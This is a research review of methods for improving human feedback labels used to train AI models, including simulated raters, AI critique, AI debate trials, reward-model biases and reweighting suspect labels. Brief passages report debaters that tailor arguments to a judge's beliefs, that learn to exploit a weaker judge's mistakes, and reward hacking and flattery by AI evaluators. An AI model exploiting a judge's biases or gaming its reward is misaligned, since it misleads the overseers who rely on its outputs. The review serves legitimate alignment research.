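If discussion improves AI models' judgements, researchers might want to test a discussion procedure on simulated raters before paying people. Shao tested this approach by replaying the 100 human discussions of the Wason task with AI agents. Each agent started with one participant's initial answer and did not see the correct answer or the human conversation. The agents used a DeepSeek model in either chat or reasoning mode.

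The simulated groups agreed far too often. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, the humans reached full agreement in 51.1% of cases, compared with 85.2% for the simulated agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The agents almost never stayed silent, whereas a fifth of the people did. Continuing each discussion for a fixed number of rounds, instead of stopping once the agents agreed, made little difference.

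The agents' agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words like "maple" and "lantern" so that the agents could not rely on a memorised answer. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of the groups still reached full agreement, but three-quarters of those agreed on a wrong answer.

Another test, on the original puzzle, showed how much the agents in chat mode influenced each other. When they could not see each other's messages, 26.3% of the groups agreed on the right answer and 4.7% on a wrong one. When they could, 55.0% agreed on the right answer and 32.0% on a wrong one, so the messages spread errors as well as right answers.

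A developer cannot correct for this by assuming that simulated groups always agree too much. In a small test with five groups discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, the simulated groups converged less than the human ones.

Shao's results are compatible with those of Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, who tested whether discussion made the models more accurate, not whether the models behaved like people. A developer could use a mixed group of models as an extra judge if they check its accuracy. But simulated raters are unreliable evidence of how many people would change a label, keep quiet or hold on to a minority view.

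### Reflecting with an AI system before the discussion

An AI system can also prepare people for a discussion instead of replacing them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, each participant spent seven minutes either watching an unrelated video, writing responses to set questions, or talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how someone on the other side might reason, but did not argue for a position.

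A language model then scored the messages in each discussion on qualities such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Groups that had reflected in writing scored no higher than the video groups, and before the discussion began, their members held slightly more extreme opinions than the video watchers did.

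The chatbot also led people to reconsider sooner. Before the discussion, 30.1% of people who had used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount on average.

The benefit came mainly in groups whose members started on opposite sides. In the 88 groups without opposing views, discussion quality was similar in all three conditions. Li and colleagues tried to include a supporter and an opponent in every group, but opinion on ending federal funding for public broadcasting was so lopsided that 52.8% of the groups discussing it had only one side. A developer whose raters share a bias would also be short of dissenters.

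The experiment measured the quality of the discussions, not whether they led people to better judgements, and a group can justify a shared mistake politely and at length. A chatbot might still help raters who share a bias if it asked a question aimed at a specific bias, such as whether they would accept the same claim in a more hesitant tone. A developer could test this by giving raters altered pairs before the chatbot conversation, after it, and again after the discussion.

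## Giving a rater opposing arguments from AI systems

Raters who share a bias may have nobody in the group to argue against it, but an AI system can write that opposing argument for every item. In AI critique, a system points out faults in an output before the rater judges it. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and the rater decides between them. In trials with human judges, people who heard both sides abandoned fewer correct answers than people who heard from only one adviser. There is much less evidence that debate makes anyone aware of a bias.

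### How critique and debate work

In critique, the rater reads an output and an AI-written list of its faults, such as a claim that contradicts the source. The rater checks each point and then records a label. The critic can be the same model that wrote the output. The list shows the rater where to look, which should help someone who tends to stop reading before the last paragraph. But the list may include a fault that isn't there or leave out the worst one, so the rater has to be able to check the critique.

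Debate takes more steps. Suppose a rater must choose between an assertive and a hesitant answer to a medical question. The rater first records a choice and a confidence score. One AI system then argues for the assertive answer and another for the hesitant one, and they reply to each other, typically over three rounds. The system defending the hesitant answer might point out that the assertive one sounds surer than the evidence allows. In some versions, the rater can question the systems. The rater then chooses again.

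Unlike raters in a discussion, who have their own views and can change them, an AI debater argues its assigned side even when that side is wrong, because the developer has told or trained it to win. A single rater decides, so there is no majority to copy and no need to reach agreement. A developer can also run a debate on every item, including those where all the raters would have made the same mistake and had nothing to discuss. But a rater who misunderstands an argument has no colleague to correct them.

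### Early experiments

Saunders and colleagues proposed self-critique in 2022. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites two early debate experiments from 2022 in which short debates failed to help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with debates written by people. The judge could see only the excerpts of the passage that the debaters chose to reveal. According to *Arguing for the Truth*, a later report on AI debate, judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer.

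These judges lacked information that the debaters could supply. A biased rater may already have the information but misjudge it, so later researchers chose judges based on their beliefs.

### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges had to decide whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave an answer and a confidence score before hearing any arguments, and again at the end.

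In the debates, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
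|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, and the latter was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, though this contrast between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13). In their abstract, Rahman and colleagues describe the two gaps as improvements, which could give the false impression that debate helped mainstream judges three times as much as sceptics.

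The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so their beliefs had little effect on how many claims they got right, though they may have been wrong about different ones. The trial is therefore better evidence of how people with strong beliefs respond to arguments than of whether debate removes a bias caused by those beliefs.

The final conference version adds claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

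### Judges with mistaken beliefs about technology

In the trial by Carro and colleagues, people's beliefs greatly affected their accuracy from the start. The researchers asked them about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each person first said whether they thought the development had happened, then chose between a true and a false claim about a detail. For example, the true claim might be that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false claim.

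Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the two claims, without knowing what the judge believed. Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a consultancy group of 80, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

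Two more groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion. Including them gives a more reliable estimate, with accuracy across all 324 people rising from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points instead of 16.

In the main debate group, people with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those with the right belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Debate narrowed the gap between them from 42 points to 26. But after reading a debate, people with the wrong belief still chose the false claim more often than the true one. Each belief group had only about 45 people, and neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself.

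Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Among the 127 people who discussed it with each other, accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion.

### Keeping right answers

Both trials counted how often people switched from right to wrong (harmful switches) and from wrong to right (helpful switches). The table gives both rates, calculated from the published results. The debate figures for Carro and colleagues cover all 324 people.

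| Trial | Protocol | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers changed to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 16% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy came from people keeping right answers that a lone consultant would have talked them out of. Debate did not correct more wrong answers in either trial.

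This makes sense because a consultant argues for a falsehood in about half the sessions, and nobody replies. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who had been right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and judges who had been wrong switched 75% of the time when it argued for the right one. The truth was more persuasive even with only one side speaking, but judges still often gave up correct answers.

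Consultancy is therefore a weak baseline. Neither trial included people who spent the same time reconsidering alone or reading the sources themselves, so some of the gain from debate may have come from a second look, as in *MicroTalk*. The trials show that two opposing advisers are safer than one who is wrong half the time, but not that debate is better than careful solitary work.

Debate also left people with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than a constant 50% would have scored. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, average confidence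 rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, although accuracy did not improve.

Confidence after a debate still predicted accuracy to some extent. Carro and colleagues found that judgements with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements in that analysis. A developer who kept only these high-confidence judgements would discard many labels.

### An adviser who is usually right

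A developer's model may be right far more than half the time, and raters may know this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* (2025) with 192 online participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers described as right most of the time but not always. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

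Before the conversation, half the participants read an AI-written argument for each answer. This resembles the instruction to consider the opposite, except that the participants did not have to think of the opposing case themselves. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The model alone scored 75%.

However, participants who had seen both arguments were significantly more accurate on questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The final conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), treats the experiment as preliminary and omits this finding.

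Seeing both arguments seems to have made people follow the model less. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer would on average have moved to about 74% after seeing the arguments, and to about 83% without them. The size of this effect did not clearly depend on whether the model was right. A general drop in trust helps when the model is wrong but can hurt when it is right. Participants who saw both arguments also had significantly worse Brier scores.

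A similar experiment did not find a clear benefit when the model was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so people could be shown two wrong ones.

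### Searching for errors online

Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave people more time and let them look things up. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, saw the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimates again. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, a simple form of critique.

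The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Research brought people closer to the right answers on average, but it also made both groups more confident in the model's answer when that answer was wrong. Many took the lack of contradictory evidence as support. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Poor critiques may have been part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the items on its lists were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. The lists made people less willing to accept the model's right answers but no less willing to accept its wrong ones, so such a critique can make people's judgements worse.

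Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had taken fewer turns with the model (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). This suggests people may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they did not. A rater who does this adds nothing on the hardest questions. Training on the resulting labels would reward the model for its own opinions, including its mistakes.

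### Why the trials disagree

The results look less contradictory when we separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people were right about 82% of the time when the model's own answer was right and 38% of the time when it was wrong. So people were about equally easy to mislead in both. Overall accuracy was higher in Recchia and colleagues' experiment (71% compared with 60%) mainly because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions instead of half.

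This also affects how useful debate appears. If Rahman and colleagues' consultant had been right 75% of the time, and judges had responded to it in the same way, the judges' accuracy would have been 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37%, or about 72%, slightly better than the 70.1% they reached with debate. Judges would have done equally well with either method if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time. These estimates are rough, because people might trust a more reliable consultant more, including when it is wrong.

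Human feedback is most valuable on the questions that the model gets wrong, but on those questions most judges who had a single adviser ended up with the wrong answer. The fact that a single adviser is usually right is therefore not enough reason for developers to rely on one.

The arguments also differed. Rahman and colleagues' debaters replied to each other over three rounds and cited sources, so a judge could see whether a claim held up against an objection. Recchia and colleagues' participants read one argument for each side, with no replies, and then talked to a model that could give its own view. A person who knows no Lojban may also find it harder to check an argument about its grammar than one about masks.

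Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it considers right. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any method had beaten open consultancy. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested open consultancy in their trials, because both assigned the consultant its answer.

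### Speaking order and the judge's own views

The format of a debate can introduce its own biases. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier study by Carro and several of the same colleagues, compared debates where the two sides took turns with debates where they wrote at the same time. Taking turns gave a significant advantage to the second speaker, who could answer the first speaker's argument.

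Carro and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 trial by having both debaters write each round at the same time, when they could see only the earlier rounds. They also prepared every debate in two versions, with the arguments in opposite orders, to offset any position bias.

Debaters can also adapt to the judge. In the earlier study, the researchers gave each model a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own and let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. If a developer lets debaters pick their positions, a judge with a strong bias may hear two arguments for the side it already favours. Assigning the debaters opposing sides prevents this, though they can still tailor their arguments to the judge.

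Letting debaters tailor their arguments to a judge's beliefs did not reduce the judge's accuracy in the one comparison that Rahman and colleagues made. They replaced the human judges with AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their beliefs and 77.3% of the time when the debaters did not. However, nobody had trained the debaters to exploit those beliefs, and an AI playing a sceptic may be easier to persuade than a real sceptic.

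The earlier study also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This favours the truth when the model's belief is right, but it favours the false side when the model is wrong, which is where a rater most needs help. Arguments against the model's own beliefs nevertheless received higher ratings for quality when compared side by side, so a developer should not assume that the better-written argument will be the more persuasive one.

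Debate is also weak when both sides are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested it on coding and reasoning tasks with weak judges and let the debaters choose their own answers. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so. Raters who compare two flawed outputs could face the same problem. A developer could let them reject both so that they don't have to reward the more convincing one.

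### Exposing a bias, working around it or exploiting it

No judge in these trials was asked whether they had noticed a bias in their own thinking. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing for a lasting change, by having 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judge a different claim on the same topic. After a debate about the 1970s ban, for example, a person might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Anyone who had stopped believing that supersonic aircraft never existed should have found that question easier.

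People judged 50.6% of claims correctly before the debate and 58.4% of the new claims correctly after it, which was still not significantly better than guessing. Among the 48 people who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. Some of them may have changed their underlying belief, but the comparison uses different questions and too few people to be sure.

On this evidence, debate mostly improves a judge's labels without reducing the judge's bias. A sceptical judge can reject a false claim about masks because one debater shows that the cited study found something else, but remain just as sceptical about the next claim and still need a debater for the next comparison.

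The risk that debaters will exploit a bias should grow once developers train them to win. Carro and colleagues cite research in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another project they cite, training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the developer wanted. Both projects used AI feedback, and neither the Rahman trial nor the Carro trial trained a model on people's verdicts. Irving and Askell's conjecture about a threshold of ability concerns whether human judges would be good enough for training to favour honesty.

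An investigator could distinguish the three possibilities by having raters judge some pairs altered for tone alone, others with debaters, and then new ones alone again. If debate exposes the bias, raters should favour the assertive versions less in the final round than in the first. If debate only works around the bias, the improvement should disappear once the debaters are gone. If trained debaters exploit the bias, raters should favour the assertive versions more when debaters are present, and increasingly so as training continues. The investigator should also track the tone of the debaters' speeches, because a rater who is swayed by an assertive answer may also be swayed by an assertive debater.

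## Comparing the methods and choosing among them

A developer choosing among these methods would want an experiment that tests them all on the same AI outputs and checks the results against a careful approximation of the idealised judge. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest studies compare some of the methods, on factual claims or medical images. UK AISI still lists whether discussion, confidence weighting or extra time improves alignment as an open question.

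### How far the direct comparisons go

The trial by Carro and colleagues makes the broadest comparison, because it applied consultancy, debate, discussion and voting to the same set of true and false claims. Voting appears to be the most accurate method, but it improved only slightly on the individual answers it was based on. The researchers did not assign anyone to vote, and instead calculated the votes afterwards from answers that people had given separately. The share of groups whose majority was right rose from 43.1% before a debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident members counted for more. About 61% of individual answers were right after the debate, so majority voting added only a point or two, and confidence weighting four or five. With roughly 72 groups, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

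Discussion did not add significantly to the benefit of the debate. When people discussed the claims with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Every discussion followed a debate, so the trial did not test discussion on its own. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves, without having experts check them.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The specialists graded alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Working alone, each had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the consensus graded moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three had caught 88%, and the remaining 12% were identified only through discussion.

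This study applied solitary judgement, discussion and an expert standard to the same items. However, the standard came from the discussion, so the discussion was bound to score 100%. If one specialist persuaded the others to accept a wrong answer, that answer counted as correct.

Other comparisons have no outside standard. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts alone and then discussed the ones they disagreed about. They settled nearly all of them, and 69.3% of the changed labels moved in the same direction, apparently because one expert had missed a contradiction that the other had caught. A lopsided result like this is an easily obtained warning sign of systematic error, though one persuasive person could also produce it. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), 12 Montréal residents rated street images alone and then in groups. *The urban right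 to AI* (2026) reports that discussing such images increased agreement, and that people agreed more about how attractive a street was than about how inclusive it was. Neither result shows whether the group ratings were better.

### A fair trial

A trial could settle the matter for one bias at a time, such as a preference for assertive answers. Raters would judge a set of items alone, spend a fixed time in one of five conditions, and record their final answers in private. They would then judge a new set of items alone.

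The solitary rounds at the beginning and end would include pairs altered to differ only in tone. A move towards an even split on these pairs would show that the bias had weakened. Raters should not discuss them, because that would reveal the purpose of the test. They would instead discuss comparisons in which the correct answer is known. The assertive answer would be wrong in half of these, so that the investigator could count both helpful and harmful switches. Raters would also discuss some ordinary feedback items, which a reference panel would judge separately.

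| Condition | What raters do before the final answer | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | Watch an unrelated video | – | – |
| Reconsidering alone | Reread the items and write down reasons | Rating alone | A second look and having to give reasons |
| Seeing votes | The same, after seeing how two others voted | Reconsidering alone | Knowing what others chose |
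| Discussing | See the votes and exchange reasons | Seeing votes | Hearing and answering other people's reasons |
| Reading AI arguments | Read an AI-written argument for each answer | Reconsidering alone | Opposing arguments without other raters |

If reconsidering alone helps as much as discussion, the developer can save the cost of bringing people together. If seeing votes makes raters agree more without making them more accurate, they are copying each other. Comparing discussion directly with AI arguments would also be useful, but it would not show why one worked better, because the two differ in who argues, how well they argue, and whether the rater can reply.

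The unrelated video comes from the trial of chatbot-guided reflection by Li and colleagues, who used one to keep the delay before the discussion equal. They also asked participants only for their initial opinion beforehand, because further questions might have prompted them to reflect. A rater trial that asks for reasons first should therefore ask for them in every condition. It should also track dropouts. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people, but only 1,173 ended up in groups where everyone finished. If unhappy groups left more often than solitary raters, the remaining groups would make discussion look better than it is.

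The AI's arguments should not reveal which answer it prefers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who saw GPT-4's suggested labels chose labels that overlapped with those suggestions at least 40% more, at the usual threshold for a majority, than the labels of people who did not see them. If a trial showed raters both the AI's preference and its arguments, researchers could not tell whether the arguments had persuaded the raters or the raters had deferred to the AI.

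Raters should give their final answers privately, because requiring consensus can change the result. When Carro and colleagues put copies of one AI model on panels of three and required them to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When each copy could keep its own answer, accuracy barely changed, from 51.1% to 50.0%. People may behave differently, but collecting private answers takes almost no extra effort. Raters should also be able to say that they cannot judge an item, without a penalty, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

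Before the trial, the investigator should check whether raters understand the instructions. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find missing and ambiguous rules, and revised the guidelines before collecting the real labels. Otherwise, discussion might appear to remove bias when it only clarified the instructions.

### The reference panel

The panel stands in for the idealised judge on items without a known answer. Its members should come from outside the pool of raters and have subject knowledge, access to sources and perhaps an hour per item. They should not know which condition a label came from. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) cites research suggesting that quick judgements lean on obvious cues such as fluency, while later ones can draw on the results of using the answer. The panel could therefore try out outputs such as code or travel plans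 before judging them.

The panel can still be wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people make systematic errors on some tasks that lack clear criteria, so their approval does not show that an answer is correct. It notes that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light, despite a lack of evidence. An investigator can at least test the panel by slipping altered pairs into its work. If the panel favours assertive versions as much as the raters do, it cannot serve as a standard for that bias. Where its members still disagree after sharing what they know, the investigator should record the split and not force a verdict.

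### Why groups are the unit of analysis

People who have talked to each other no longer provide independent evidence. If one persuasive rater wins over two others, the researchers have observed one successful argument, not three. Carro and colleagues accounted for this with statistical tests that treat everyone in the same discussion as a cluster, and Li and colleagues gave each of their 391 groups a single score for discussion quality.

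The formula for correlated raters also applies here. If the answers of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.5, then 300 people in groups of three provide as much information as 150 independent people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested a correction of this kind on panels of AI judges. For panels built from one model, predictions that assumed independent errors missed the panels' accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9.3 on another. Allowing for correlation reduced these gaps to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

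Suppose raters choose the assertive version 62% of the time, and discussion would reduce this to 56%. Suppose also that each rater judges 20 altered pairs at the end, that raters' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the final scores of raters who talked to each other correlate at 0.3. The trial would then need about 42 groups of three per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Treating all raters as independent would give only 32. If the investigator tests all four contrasts in the table and tightens the significance threshold accordingly, the trial would need about 60 groups per condition, or 900 people in total.

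The investigator should form groups of three before assigning them to conditions, even for conditions in which the members never meet. Every condition then has the same mix of groups, and the investigator can compare group averages across conditions.

### What discussion costs

A developer who is not running a trial still has to decide how much discussion to pay for. Suppose three people rate 1,000 comparisons alone, each spending a minute per comparison, and disagree about 200 of them. Three people then discuss each disputed comparison for ten minutes. The developer also audits 5% of the 800 unanimous comparisons, using the same amount of rater time for each, because disagreement does not reveal errors that all three raters share.

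| Step | Items | Rater-minutes per item | Total rater-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three solitary ratings | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Discussing disputed items | 200 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Auditing unanimous items | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| **Total** | | | **10,200** |

Discussing all 1,000 items would cost 30,000 rater-minutes on top of the solitary ratings, for a total of 33,000.

An estimate of 200 disputed items may be too low. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people choosing between two outputs agreed with a kappa of 0.47. If three raters agree that much and each answer is equally common, they will split on about 40% of the items. The discussions would then take 12,000 rater-minutes and the whole programme 15,900. The share of disputed items is higher still with five raters and a finer scale. Subasic and colleagues' raters, for example, agreed completely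 on only about a quarter of items.

An audit of 40 items may also be too small. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of the unanimous ones. If 3.7% of unanimous labels are wrong, an audit of 40 has a 22% chance of finding no errors. Doubling the audit to 80 items reduces that chance to 5% and takes another 1,200 rater-minutes. The auditors should come from outside the rater pool.

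The 6,000 rater-minutes spent on discussion could instead be used to collect 30 more solitary votes on each disputed item. If raters are right 60% of the time on these items and err independently, a majority of all 33 votes will be right about 87% of the time, but if they share a bias, the extra votes will mostly confirm the wrong answer. A developer who doesn't know whether raters share a bias could have them discuss a random 50 of the disputed items, which would take 1,500 rater-minutes, before committing to the rest.

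### Matching the method to the problem

Each method exposes some problems and misses others.

| Suspected problem | Method most likely to expose it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual quirk | Repeated items for inconsistency; altered pairs and comparison with other raters for a stable bias | Good for inconsistency. A stable bias is also detectable, but may take about 200 altered pairs per rater |
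| Misread rule | A pilot round, then discussion in which raters cite the rule | Good where written rules exist, as in *Cicero*. Nobody has tested it on open-ended preferences |
| Shared bias | Known answers or altered pairs, given to the whole pool | Good for a feature someone thought to test. Weak for discussion and AI arguments |
| Value conflict | Separate ratings, then discussion to see whether the difference survives once people agree on the facts and rules | Limited. Researchers rarely separate values from knowledge or bias |

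The clearest advantage of discussion is that it exposes misread rules. In Krause and colleagues' study, it revealed two problems that repeated items would not have. Some specialists were applying the wrong distance when deciding whether fatty deposits near the centre of the retina called for a referral, and the specialists also drew the boundaries between grades differently. Many disagreements disappeared once they settled on more precise definitions.

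AI arguments are not the first choice for any of the four problems. They can correct answers, as debate did in the trial by Rahman and colleagues, but there is little evidence that they expose the bias behind a wrong answer. They may be most useful for correcting individual labels once altered pairs have revealed a bias that the whole pool shares.

A developer who suspects a conflict of values should avoid removing raters just because they disagree with the rest. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends checking whether each rater's own answers are consistent instead, so that careless raters are removed without losing consistent minorities. Chen and Zhang found that people who are unsure what a comment means are better served by seeing its context, so some disputed items need added context rather than more discussion or different raters.

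The cheapest approach is to add repeated items and altered pairs to the raters' ordinary work first, then hold discussions on a small sample of disputes. If these discussions mostly uncover misread rules, rewriting the instructions will help more than further discussion, because it will help with every later item rather than only the items discussed.

### How biases reach the reward model

A corrected label matters only if it changes the trained model, and reward models do not simply reproduce their raters' judgements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared reward models with human judges on five features: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. It tested four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, on the altered pairs that people had judged. The models' choices conflicted with the majority of three human judges 39.4% of the time.

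People chose the longer version in 33.7% of the pairs altered for length, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. For length alone, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67.

The researchers suggest that the models had magnified slight imbalances in their training labels. This explanation fits the models' preference for lists and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the output with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the output with jargon won 54.4% of the time. But the longer output lost slightly more often than it won, and when only one output was vague, it almost always lost, at least by the study's automatic measure. The models' preference for long and vague answers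 must have some other source, perhaps an association with features the researchers did not measure. Removing a bias from the labels may not remove it from the reward model, so developers should run their altered pairs through the reward model as well.

A reward model can agree with people and still judge badly. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of those pairs, because people liked lists almost as much. If a preference for lists is a bias, comparing the model with its raters would not reveal it.

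The researchers also tried a remedy that did not require new human labels. They took training pairs in which neither output had the unwanted feature and used a language model to add it to the rejected output. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, which taught them that the feature did not make an answer better. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and scores on a general benchmark barely changed. However, conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeing with the user, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. They did not train a language model with the improved reward models.

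### Trusting suspect labels less

Developers can also keep doubtful labels but give them less influence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor β to the choice model:

P(A preferred) = σ(β(qA − qB))

When β is close to zero, the formula predicts a coin toss however different the outputs are, so the label teaches the reward model almost nothing. Developers usually give every label the same β. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each label:

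β = σ(k(θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice, θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and a label with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. The judge assesses the rater's chosen answer rather than the question, so a rater who avoids a well-known trap keeps full influence.

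Horter and colleagues tested this on questions about 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. Each question had a right answer and a biased one, and simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these labels in the usual way gave the right answer 1.8% of the time. With the adjusted β, the model was right 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. When the simulated raters preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with the adjusted β was still right 53.5% of the time.

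The result depends on how well the AI judge detects bias. With three biased labels for every correct one, the right answer scores higher only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. β values of 0.95 and 0.05 easily meet this condition. But less decisive D values of 0.4 and 0.6 give β values of 0.73 and 0.27, and the biased answer still scores higher. In the experiment, results improved by over 80 percentage points relative to ordinary training for biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for those it detected less than 55% of the time.

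The judge's task was easier than assessing real feedback because it only had to choose between a right answer and a textbook error. An AI judge may also share the bias it is supposed to find. The AI evaluators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred the version that agreed more with the user about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so similar models might not flag flattery. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI system decide which human choices to believe risks paternalism. The risk is greatest when raters disagree about values, since the judge could mistake an unusual preference for a bias.

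### Why better labels may not make a better model

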